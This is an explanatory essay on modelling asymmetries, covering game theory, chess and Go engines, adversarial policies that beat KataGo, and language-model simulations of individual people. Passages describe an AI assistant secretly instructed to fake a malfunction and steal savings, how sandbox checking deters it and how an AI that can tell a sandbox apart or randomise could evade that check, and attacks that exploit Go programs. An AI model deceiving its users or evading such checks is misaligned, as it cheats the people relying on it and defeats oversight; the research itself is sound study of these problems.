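# When one agent can model another far better than it is modelled in return

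## What does it mean to model someone better than they model you?

In game theory and computer science, one agent models another when it predicts what the other will do. A chess player models her opponent when she expects him to take the pawn. A car dealer models a customer when he guesses the price at which she will walk out. In most dealings both sides model each other, but seldom equally well. A modelling asymmetry exists when one party, the better modeller, predicts the other's choices more accurately than the other predicts its choices. Economists, psychologists and designers of game-playing programs have studied such asymmetries. The subject now matters to people who supervise AI systems too, because developers train those systems on enormous records of human behaviour.

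*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the computer-science literature, defines a model broadly as any function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, its goals or its general type, such as "defensive". Choices are the best thing to measure because an observer can check them. A's accuracy about B is then the share of B's choices that A predicts correctly on some set of occasions, and the asymmetry is the difference between A's accuracy about B and B's accuracy about A. Both accuracies depend on the occasions and on the number of options. Predicting 57% of someone's chess moves is impressive because most positions allow dozens of legal moves, but 57% is only slightly better than chance when the person is choosing heads or tails.

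People mostly predict each other by inferring what the other person wants and believes. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, after Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978, online 2010). They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. A model can also predict behaviour without inferring mental states. Fictitious play, one of the oldest methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey, counts how often the opponent has made each move and predicts the same proportions in future.

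### What a prediction is worth

A prediction is useful only if someone acts on it. The best response to another agent is the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each thing the other agent might do by its probability. Predicting and responding are separate abilities, which Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues call literal and functional theory of mind in their position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024). They found that many open-source language models were good at predicting a partner but poor at adapting to one, even when the partner followed a very simple policy.

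The value of a prediction is easiest to calculate in a zero-sum game, a game in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Take matching pennies with stakes of 1. Two players, Even and Odd, show heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd, and otherwise Odd wins 1 from Even. Even's best response is to show whatever she expects Odd to show. If she guesses right with probability p, she wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so her average earnings per round are

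p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Accuracy of 60% therefore earns Even 0.2 a round, or 20 over a hundred rounds. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, she can reach that accuracy by always showing heads, without any insight into his thinking. Now suppose that Odd also acts on a guess, showing the opposite of what he expects from her. He guesses right exactly when the coins differ, so his accuracy is 1 − p. Even's earnings per round, 2p − 1, therefore equal the difference between her accuracy and his, which is the modelling asymmetry in this game.

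Odd can close the gap by flipping his coin and showing whatever comes up. Then p is one half for every opponent, and 2p − 1 is zero. Flipping is Odd's minimax strategy, the one that guarantees the best worst-case result. If he shows heads with some other probability h, an opponent who has worked out h can win an average of |2h − 1| from him per round, which is zero only when h = 1/2. Karlin and Peres (2015) set out the general theorem in *Game Theory, Alive*. Every two-person zero-sum game of this kind has a value, such that one player can guarantee winning at least that much on average and the other can guarantee losing no more, even if each knows the other's strategy. Knowing that Odd flips a fair coin doesn't help his opponent, though seeing how the coin landed would. But a coin-flipper also averages zero against someone who shows heads every time, whom he could otherwise exploit.

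Most dealings between people are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly coincide. In these games, the better modeller does not always come out ahead. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a small example. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
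| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can foresee the other's move, Column plays Left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever Row does. Row's best response is Down, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. Now suppose Row can foresee Column's move perfectly, with no deduction from its payoff, and Column knows this. Column would get 1 from playing Left, because Row would respond with Down, but 2 from playing Right, because Row would respond with Up. Column therefore plays Right, and Row gets 1 instead of 2. Row is worse off because its foresight lets Column commit to a move. The same paper proves that this cannot happen in zero-sum games, where the ability to foresee the other's move benefits only the player who has it.

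### Where the gap comes from

One party may predict better because it has more data about the other, can reason through more steps, or has direct access to the other's workings. Real cases usually combine these advantages, but each can exist alone.

The plainest advantage is data. Early attempts to predict a particular person's chess moves improved on a general model of players at the same strength only for people with about 5,000 recorded games, roughly a thousand hours of play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues cut the requirement to 20 games in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025). They first trained a model on a varied set of players with long records, then matched each newcomer to the most similar of those players and adjusted from there. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, a small gain but comparable to what earlier methods achieved with 5,000 games. So a party that has watched many people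 needs to see much less of the next one, while the individual has no such archive to draw on when trying to predict the machine.

Steps of reasoning matter when each side's best choice depends on what the other expects. The standard illustration is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number nearest two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A player who expects everyone else to pick at random should choose two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33.3 should choose 22.2, and the next step down is 14.8. After k steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's, and *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* notes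 that this holds for groups of both 10 and 100.

Level-k reasoning is the general form of this ladder. A level-k player chooses the best reply to an opponent they assume reasons exactly one step less deeply. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) writes this as a(k) = BR(a(k−1)), where a(k) is the level-k player's action and BR means "best response to". Assuming exactly one step is crude, and a common refinement, which *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* describes, has each player reply to a mixture of all the lower levels.

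Being able to reason many steps ahead is of little use without knowing how many steps the others will take. In 2005 the Danish newspaper Politiken ran the beauty contest, in which the winner is whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. There were 19,196 entrants and the average was about 33, so the winning number was near 22. Entrants who reasoned all the way to 0 understood the game better than the winner did, but were worse at predicting the other entrants.

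Zhang and Sarkar's experiment tests these two things separately. They built four games in which each level of reasoning, up to about ten, leads to a different move, so that a player's move reveals its depth. Four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) then played opponents of every level. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. All four models came within one level of the right answer in more than 80% of trials in every game. Three of them were exactly right 71% to 93% of the time, while Sonnet was exactly right 41% to 54% of the time and often stopped one level short. In the other condition, the models saw only a sample of 30 past moves and had to work out the opponent's level themselves. Even with the least noisy samples, exact accuracy was 80% to 91% in one game, 55% to 66% in another, 10% to 18% in a third and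 under 3% in the last. The models could mostly carry out the reasoning steps, but they could not reliably infer an opponent's depth from its past moves.

A shallow reasoner may also face a limit that more observations cannot remove. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how agents represent each other's thinking, sets the depth of reasoning that agent 1 can attribute to agent i at min(S1, Si), where S1 is agent 1's own sophistication and Si is its estimate of agent i's. An agent may therefore believe that its opponent thinks ten steps ahead but be able to work out only three of them. The theory assumes this limit and does not derive it from experiments, though the assumption is a natural one. The forum post *more on predicting agents* makes a similar point with an agent that acts on a polynomial of degree k and a predictor that can represent polynomials only up to degree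 j. If j is at least k, k + 1 clean observations are enough to make every later prediction right. If j is smaller, the predictor will keep making mistakes however long it watches. The post adds that speed is also a limit, since a correct prediction is useless if it arrives after the move. When the same situation keeps coming up, a shallow reasoner can partly get around the limit on depth by counting past choices, which can predict a deep thinker without reproducing its reasoning.

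Someone who holds an AI system's code can see what it does by running a copy as often as they like, without needing a long record or deeper reasoning. No one can do this to a human being. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Alice is considering whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

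Bobble then shares some of the source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn whether it will cheat. This creates a second, better equilibrium, in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice checks five times in six. At that rate of cheating, checking saves Alice an expected $7,000 (7% of $100,000), which is exactly what it costs, so she is equally willing to check or to trust blindly. A cheating assistant gets away with $150,000 only one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is the same as it would earn by being honest. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Here the modelled party wants to be readable, because it loses money when it is opaque.

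The calculation assumes that the assistant cannot tell a sandbox from the real environment, or at least cannot act on the difference, and that the copy behaves like the original. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that the second assumption fails if the AI can use randomness that the simulator cannot predict, which also protects the coin-flipper.

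### Private information and general skill

Private information about a good is easy to mistake for a better model of the other party. A seller who knows that a car's gearbox is failing has private information about the car, while one who can tell that this particular buyer would pay another $500 has a better model of the buyer. Either advantage may raise the price, so researchers who record only the price cannot tell which one did. Knowledge counts as modelling if it improves predictions of the other party's choices. Knowing a buyer's secret spending limit therefore counts, because it helps the seller predict which offers the buyer will accept.

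General skill is harder to separate, partly because the usual measure of it is so good at forecasting results. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a skill score in which the difference between two players gives the expected result of a match. With a win counting 1 and a draw one half, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. For players rated 2000 and 1600 the exponent is −1, so the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game, and the weaker player about 0.09. Equal ratings give 0.5. The rating comes from results alone and carries no information about how a player achieved them.

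One chess program can be much stronger than another and still be worse at predicting human moves. The best programs have played at a superhuman level for about twenty years, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well such programs predict the moves people make. The test used games from the website Lichess, with about 500,000 positions for each of nine bands of player strength. Versions of Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, picked the human's actual move 33% to 41% of the time. The best version of Leela, a neural-network engine that learns by playing itself, did so 46% of the time. Maia, a similar network that the researchers trained on human games, was right 52.9% of the time, though it would lose badly to either engine. Letting Maia search ahead through possible moves, which is how engines get much of their strength, lowered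 its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Weakening an engine did not make it a better model of weak players. The Stockfish version that searched deepest was best at predicting even fairly modest players, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. Some overlap between skill and prediction is unavoidable, because many positions have one obviously good move that everybody finds. But engines of Stockfish's type can win without modelling their opponent. Their minimax search prepares for the strongest possible reply, and as Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers saw decades ago that a program with a model of its opponent's particular weaknesses could do better still.

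*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same neural-network design can be trained either to predict people's chess moves or to play strong chess. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of people's moves on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. Trained on engine games and used in the chess engine Leela, it added more than 100 Elo points of playing strength.

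## Can you predict an agent smarter than you?

Chess engines can be far stronger than people and still predict people's moves badly. A weaker player trying to predict a stronger one faces a more basic obstacle. Suppose a club player could foresee every move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would make in any position. She could then make those moves in her own games and play as well as Deep Blue. But she loses to opponents whom Deep Blue would beat, so she cannot foresee all its moves.

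The *Vinge's Principle* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

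The argument rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose the club player could guess nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves. She would foresee every move it made in a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). If she played her guesses herself, about four of her moves would differ from Deep Blue's, and any of them might lose the game. An observer can therefore predict most of a player's moves without being able to play as well.

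The argument also depends on the predictor thinking unaided. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That would take far too long to help during a game. But if a chess program doesn't randomise, someone with a copy and a second computer can predict its moves perfectly by running the copy, without understanding chess.

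### Confidence about the outcome

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. In Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty*, the title refers to being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but fairly sure that they will achieve its goal.

You can be surer of the result than of the steps that lead to it. The entry explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal option. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can write 5% for each. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because you also know that Deep Blue picks the move its search rates highest.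 Your list of probabilities doesn't include that knowledge. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something you missed, so you should expect to do worse than before, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Go professionals reason this way about their programs. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a head start of two stones. After losing the first game, Shin said that the third move was completely unexpected and made all his preparation useless, the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). The newspaper's report on the next game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), adds that when a program starts a fight or leaves a threatened group of stones alone, a human opponent can be almost certain that the program has an answer.

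A forecaster can predict results precisely while knowing nothing about the moves, as Elo ratings show. Some inferences do not require knowing the agent's final goal. In Arbital's example, an engineer examining an alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

An agent can make plans that an observer fails to foresee even if it is not smarter than she is. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* includes the case of a program that is worse than people overall but searches among options that people rarely consider. Uncontainability is strong when the agent relies on facts the observer doesn't know, so that she would not recognise a winning plan even if she saw it. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner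 that it would cool the house.

### When strength makes play more predictable

Vinge's principle has an exception for games simple enough to play perfectly. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and that person can say in advance which moves a perfect player would avoid. Chess as a whole is far more complex, but many single positions are this simple because they have one clearly best move. This may partly explain why Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, since strong players find the best move while weak players can go wrong in many ways.

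A weaker player can sometimes make a game simpler, so that there are fewer surprises to foresee. Shin's two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points, and in the second game he tried only to keep it. He opened with a long standard sequence that left KataGo less open space in which to catch up, and he won by 4½ points. According to the news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he again avoided fights in the deciding game and won by 11½. Shin still needed exceptional skill, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move.

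### Agents that act to falsify predictions

Some agents are hard to predict, whatever their intelligence, because they gain from proving predictions wrong. Suppose the two players in matching pennies, Even and Odd, could predict each other perfectly. Even, who wins if the coins match, would show the same side as Odd. Odd, who wins if they differ, would show the opposite side from Even. The coins can't both match and differ, so at least one player must predict wrongly.

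*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) extends this reasoning to probabilistic forecasts. Given any rule that turns the history of play into a probability that the opponent will go left, an opponent can go left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and go right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round. This is called a diagonal argument, after a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor.

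To defeat a prediction rule, the opponent has to know the rule and be able to compute its output, but need not be cleverer than the predictor in any other way. Every rule has some opponent who defeats it, but most agents a predictor meets are not that opponent. Many want the prediction to come true, such as a friend on the way to an agreed meeting place, or a company that earns more when customers can check how its AI assistant behaves.

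In the diagonal argument, one side has access to the other's prediction rule. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young reached a related result for players who see only each other's past moves. In their version of matching pennies, the coins determine whether the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

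Suppose player A, who wants to match, concludes from past rounds that B will show tails. A then shows tails for certain. If B predicts well, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Any confident prediction defeats itself in this way, so the two can both predict well only if at least one of them randomises. A strictly rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected payoff. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, she will randomise only if

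0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake),

where u is the value she places on each outcome. The left side is her expected payoff from heads and the right side her expected payoff from tails. Chance fixed B's tastes before the first round, anywhere within a continuous range. By any given round only a finite number of histories are possible, so B could have arrived at only a finite number of predictions. The probability that her tastes exactly balance the equation for one of them is zero.

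This version assumes that players care only about the current round, but the full theorem covers players with any degree of patience. It starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action some chance of being played, and adds small random variations to the payoffs. Each player knows only the variations in its own payoffs. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, in the sense that its average squared prediction error does not shrink to zero.

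The theorem rules out both players predicting each other well, but it allows one to predict the other, so it is compatible with a large modelling asymmetry. It also doesn't prevent an outsider from finding patterns. Foster and Young note that when both players use fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium, even though the players cannot forecast each other's next move. The proof also assumes strict rationality. People who ignore tiny differences in payoff could randomise, which would remove the contradiction.

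Nachbar's main theorem shows that a similar conflict can arise even when both players know all the payoffs. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each estimates the bias from past rounds and plays the best response to that estimate. Unless the estimate is one half, the best response is to play one side with certainty, and which side depends on the past rounds. A coin with a fixed bias doesn't behave that way, so each player is using a strategy that the other has ruled out.

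A richer set of strategies does not solve the problem. Players might consider every strategy that depends on the last ten rounds, or every strategy that a finite computer program can carry out. If the set is neutral, which roughly means that it treats both players alike and includes trivial variants of its members, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find their best responses inside it. This holds in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and in many other games if they are impatient enough. According to the abstract of Nachbar's published version, each player ends up with a strategy to which the other had given no chance.

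Nachbar claims only that caution and rationality cannot guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction will usually fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies in the set, not all of them. With that weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where both sides do better if their choices fit together.

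### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

An agent that isn't trying to mislead anyone may still become unpredictable when its circumstances change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choice in a new setting from its behaviour in an old one. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the old setting. The observer sees the agent's actions and their results but not the model.

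They call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action in the new setting, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In its original setting, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. Now the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

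Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but the observer cannot be sure that the AI will pick it. The other 60% of patients had unhealthy blood pressure, and their records don't show how they would have fared if a drug had changed it. The AI's internal model could contain any answer. To rule out treatment 0, the observer must show that treatment 1 comes out ahead even if it fails for all of those patients and treatment 0 works for all of them. In a case like this, with two treatments and no other information about the patient, the condition is

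P₁(healthy pressure, success) + P₀(healthy pressure, failure) − 1 > 0,

where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions of all patients in the original setting under treatments 1 and 0. In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so treatment 0 remains possible. The same test for ruling out treatment 1 gives −0.8. The AI is not even weakly predictable.

The result changes if the new setting was already common in the old one. Suppose 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure. Counted as shares of all patients, treatment 1 succeeded in 85% of cases within that group and treatment 0 failed in 40%. The sum is now 0.85 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.25. Treatment 1 works for at least 85% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%, so the AI will not choose treatment 0. Because there are only two options, the AI is also strongly predictable. In this form of the test, neither of the first two terms can exceed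 the share of patients who had healthy blood pressure, so the sum can be positive only if that share is more than half, whatever the record of successes and failures.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed, but the change is completely unspecified, the observer can never rule anything out. The bounds also widen if the agent pursues a stand-in for the goal the observer has measured, and become useless if the two may be unrelated. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the bounds, as does knowing something about what causes what. These are worst-case limits, so a guess that the medical AI will choose treatment 1 may well be right, but the observer can't prove it from behaviour alone, even if the agent is no more intelligent than she is.

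### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

In Go, a weaker program has beaten a stronger one while having the better model of its opponent. KataGo learned by playing itself, and when it looks ahead, it predicts that its opponent will choose moves as it would. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

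The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins did not come from general skill at Go.

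The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Anyone who predicted the result from the players' general strength would have been just as wrong. We can therefore be confident that a stronger agent will reach its goal only if its opponents haven't found a weakness like this one.

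Some of the attacker's advantage came from having a model of KataGo in particular. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, whose moves it still predicted as if they were KataGo's. But a much simpler model was enough for one of the researchers, a strong Go player. After studying the attacker's games, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, and even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. He only had to know that such programs misjudge rings, without foreseeing each move. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often each side predicted the other's moves, so the size of the asymmetry is unknown.

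KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games with positions from the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training brought it back to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that new attackers could beat both later versions of this defence and a program they had trained through nine rounds of attack and defence.

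| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
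| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search helped in some cases. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the separately trained attacker in the last row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. The defended programs learned to stop each attack they had trained against but lost to variations that look almost the same to a person.

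In August 2026, the Chinese outlet 三言财经 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* that the eight-time world champion Ke Jie had told livestream viewers how people can still beat the best Go programs. He said they play chaotic, apparently stupid moves to wear the program down, and that this works even when the program starts nine stones ahead. His account fits the expert's earlier nine-stone win, though he was not describing a test of a particular network.

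KataGo also switched that summer to a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against ring attacks. The switch may not be enough to stop them, because they also beat a professional-level transformer that Tseng and colleagues had already trained to play Go.

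## How well can individual people be predicted?

Nobody can train against a frozen copy of a person, the way researchers did with KataGo, so predictions about an individual have to rely on records of what that person and similar people have said and done. The accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on what is being predicted.

### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge was a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, visited the families' homes and given the children psychological tests. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years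 from birth to age 9.

The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Contestants could see the outcomes for half of the families and train their models on them. The organisers held back the other half for scoring, and 160 teams made valid submissions. The score was

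R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A plain regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an age-9 measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them barely improved accuracy. A cleverer method would probably not have made much more accurate predictions from the same data.

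The best R² for grades was 0.19, which makes predictions for a single child only slightly better than predicting the average for everyone. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9 times as large. If grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points on the four-point scale, the best model would typically miss by 0.63. It does better at ranking children. Given two chosen at random, it would pick the one with the higher grades about 64% of the time, assuming that grades and predictions both follow a bell curve.

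### Why the predictions miss

Some of the error comes from the model and some from the records. In a follow-up, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two. Let X be everything on record about a child, Y the child's grades and f(X) the model's prediction. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

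The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which measures how much children with identical records differ. The second is the learning error, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the true average for children with that record. Suppose half the children with a certain record have a grade average of 2 and half have 4, and the model predicts 3.5 for all of them. The irreducible error is 1, the learning error is 0.25 and the total is 1.25. A perfect model would predict 3 and still have an error of 1.

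Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the records had missed. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games instead. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 against 3.04, partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in fact they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

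Error is irreducible only for a particular set of records. A survey with questions about neighbours might have recorded what mattered in Lola's case, though no survey at age 9 could have recorded Charles's basement. But adding variables also makes learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost no two children would share one. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate the size of either.

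### Simulating a person with a language model

Survey answers are easier to predict than grades six years ahead. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, talking about their lives and opinions. In the current version, the researchers give each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5 and tell it to answer as that person would. They compare its answers with the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

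Always picking the most common answer was right for 59.3% of the questions. Knowing a person's demographics raised this only to 60.4%, while the interview raised it to 69.4%. The interview combined with the person's other survey answers reached 72.8%. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time. The best of these simulations therefore closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of picking the most common answer and the rate at which participants matched themselves. An open-weight model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

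Retest consistency is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit. If someone says yes to a question 80% of the time, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor who always guesses yes will be right 80% of the time. So a very good model could predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them.

Researchers call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred questions. The twins scored 71.7% on questions that had been held back, with partial credit for near misses on numerical scales. The people themselves scored 81.7% when they answered the same questions again, so the twins were 88% as accurate. That ratio makes the twins look better than they are, because random guessing, which scored 59.2%, would reach 72% on the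 same measure.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test with the same participants, consisting of 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. The twins had hundreds of answers from each person, but were barely more accurate than the same language model without those answers. The twins scored 74.8%, while the model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only demographics. The difference between the full twins and the demographics-only version could easily be chance.

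The extra details about each person did help the model tell people apart. Across participants, the average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might guess 3 for both, while one that knows more might guess 3 and 5. Every guess is off by one point, but the second model ranks the two people correctly.

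The table compares these predictions with both baselines. Higher is better in the first and fourth rows, which give accuracy, and in the last row. The second and third rows give the average error, so lower is better.

| What the model predicted | Ignoring the individual | Using data about the individual | Person's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey answers (Park and colleagues) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
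| Personality scores, 1–5 scale (Park and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in economic games, 0–1 scale (Park and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Held-back questions (Toubia and colleagues) | not reported | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| 164 outcomes in new studies (Peng and colleagues) | 73.4% | 74.8% | not reported |

The gains are large in the first two rows and almost absent in the last. Part of the reason may be the language model, since Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, which is much older than Opus 5.5. But they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall. The gains seem to depend more on how close the questions were to the information the model had already been given.

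The General Social Survey covers much the same ground as the interviews. The interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey's questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten more. The new studies put people in situations they had never described.

The economic games, in which the same participants decided how to share real money or whether to cooperate, support this explanation. However much background Opus 5.5 was given, its predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone. Its simulated players also made choices closer to the one that earns the most than real people did. Toubia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their twins. About 45% of people turned down a hypothetical vaccine that was less deadly than the flu it prevented, but only 4% of the twins did.

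### Reading personality from text

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues' simulations missed people's scores by an average of 0.57 points when they had only the interview, compared with 0.65 for guessing the average score for everyone. Adding survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, a larger improvement than the interview had given, so the two-hour interview revealed fairly little about where someone stood on each trait.

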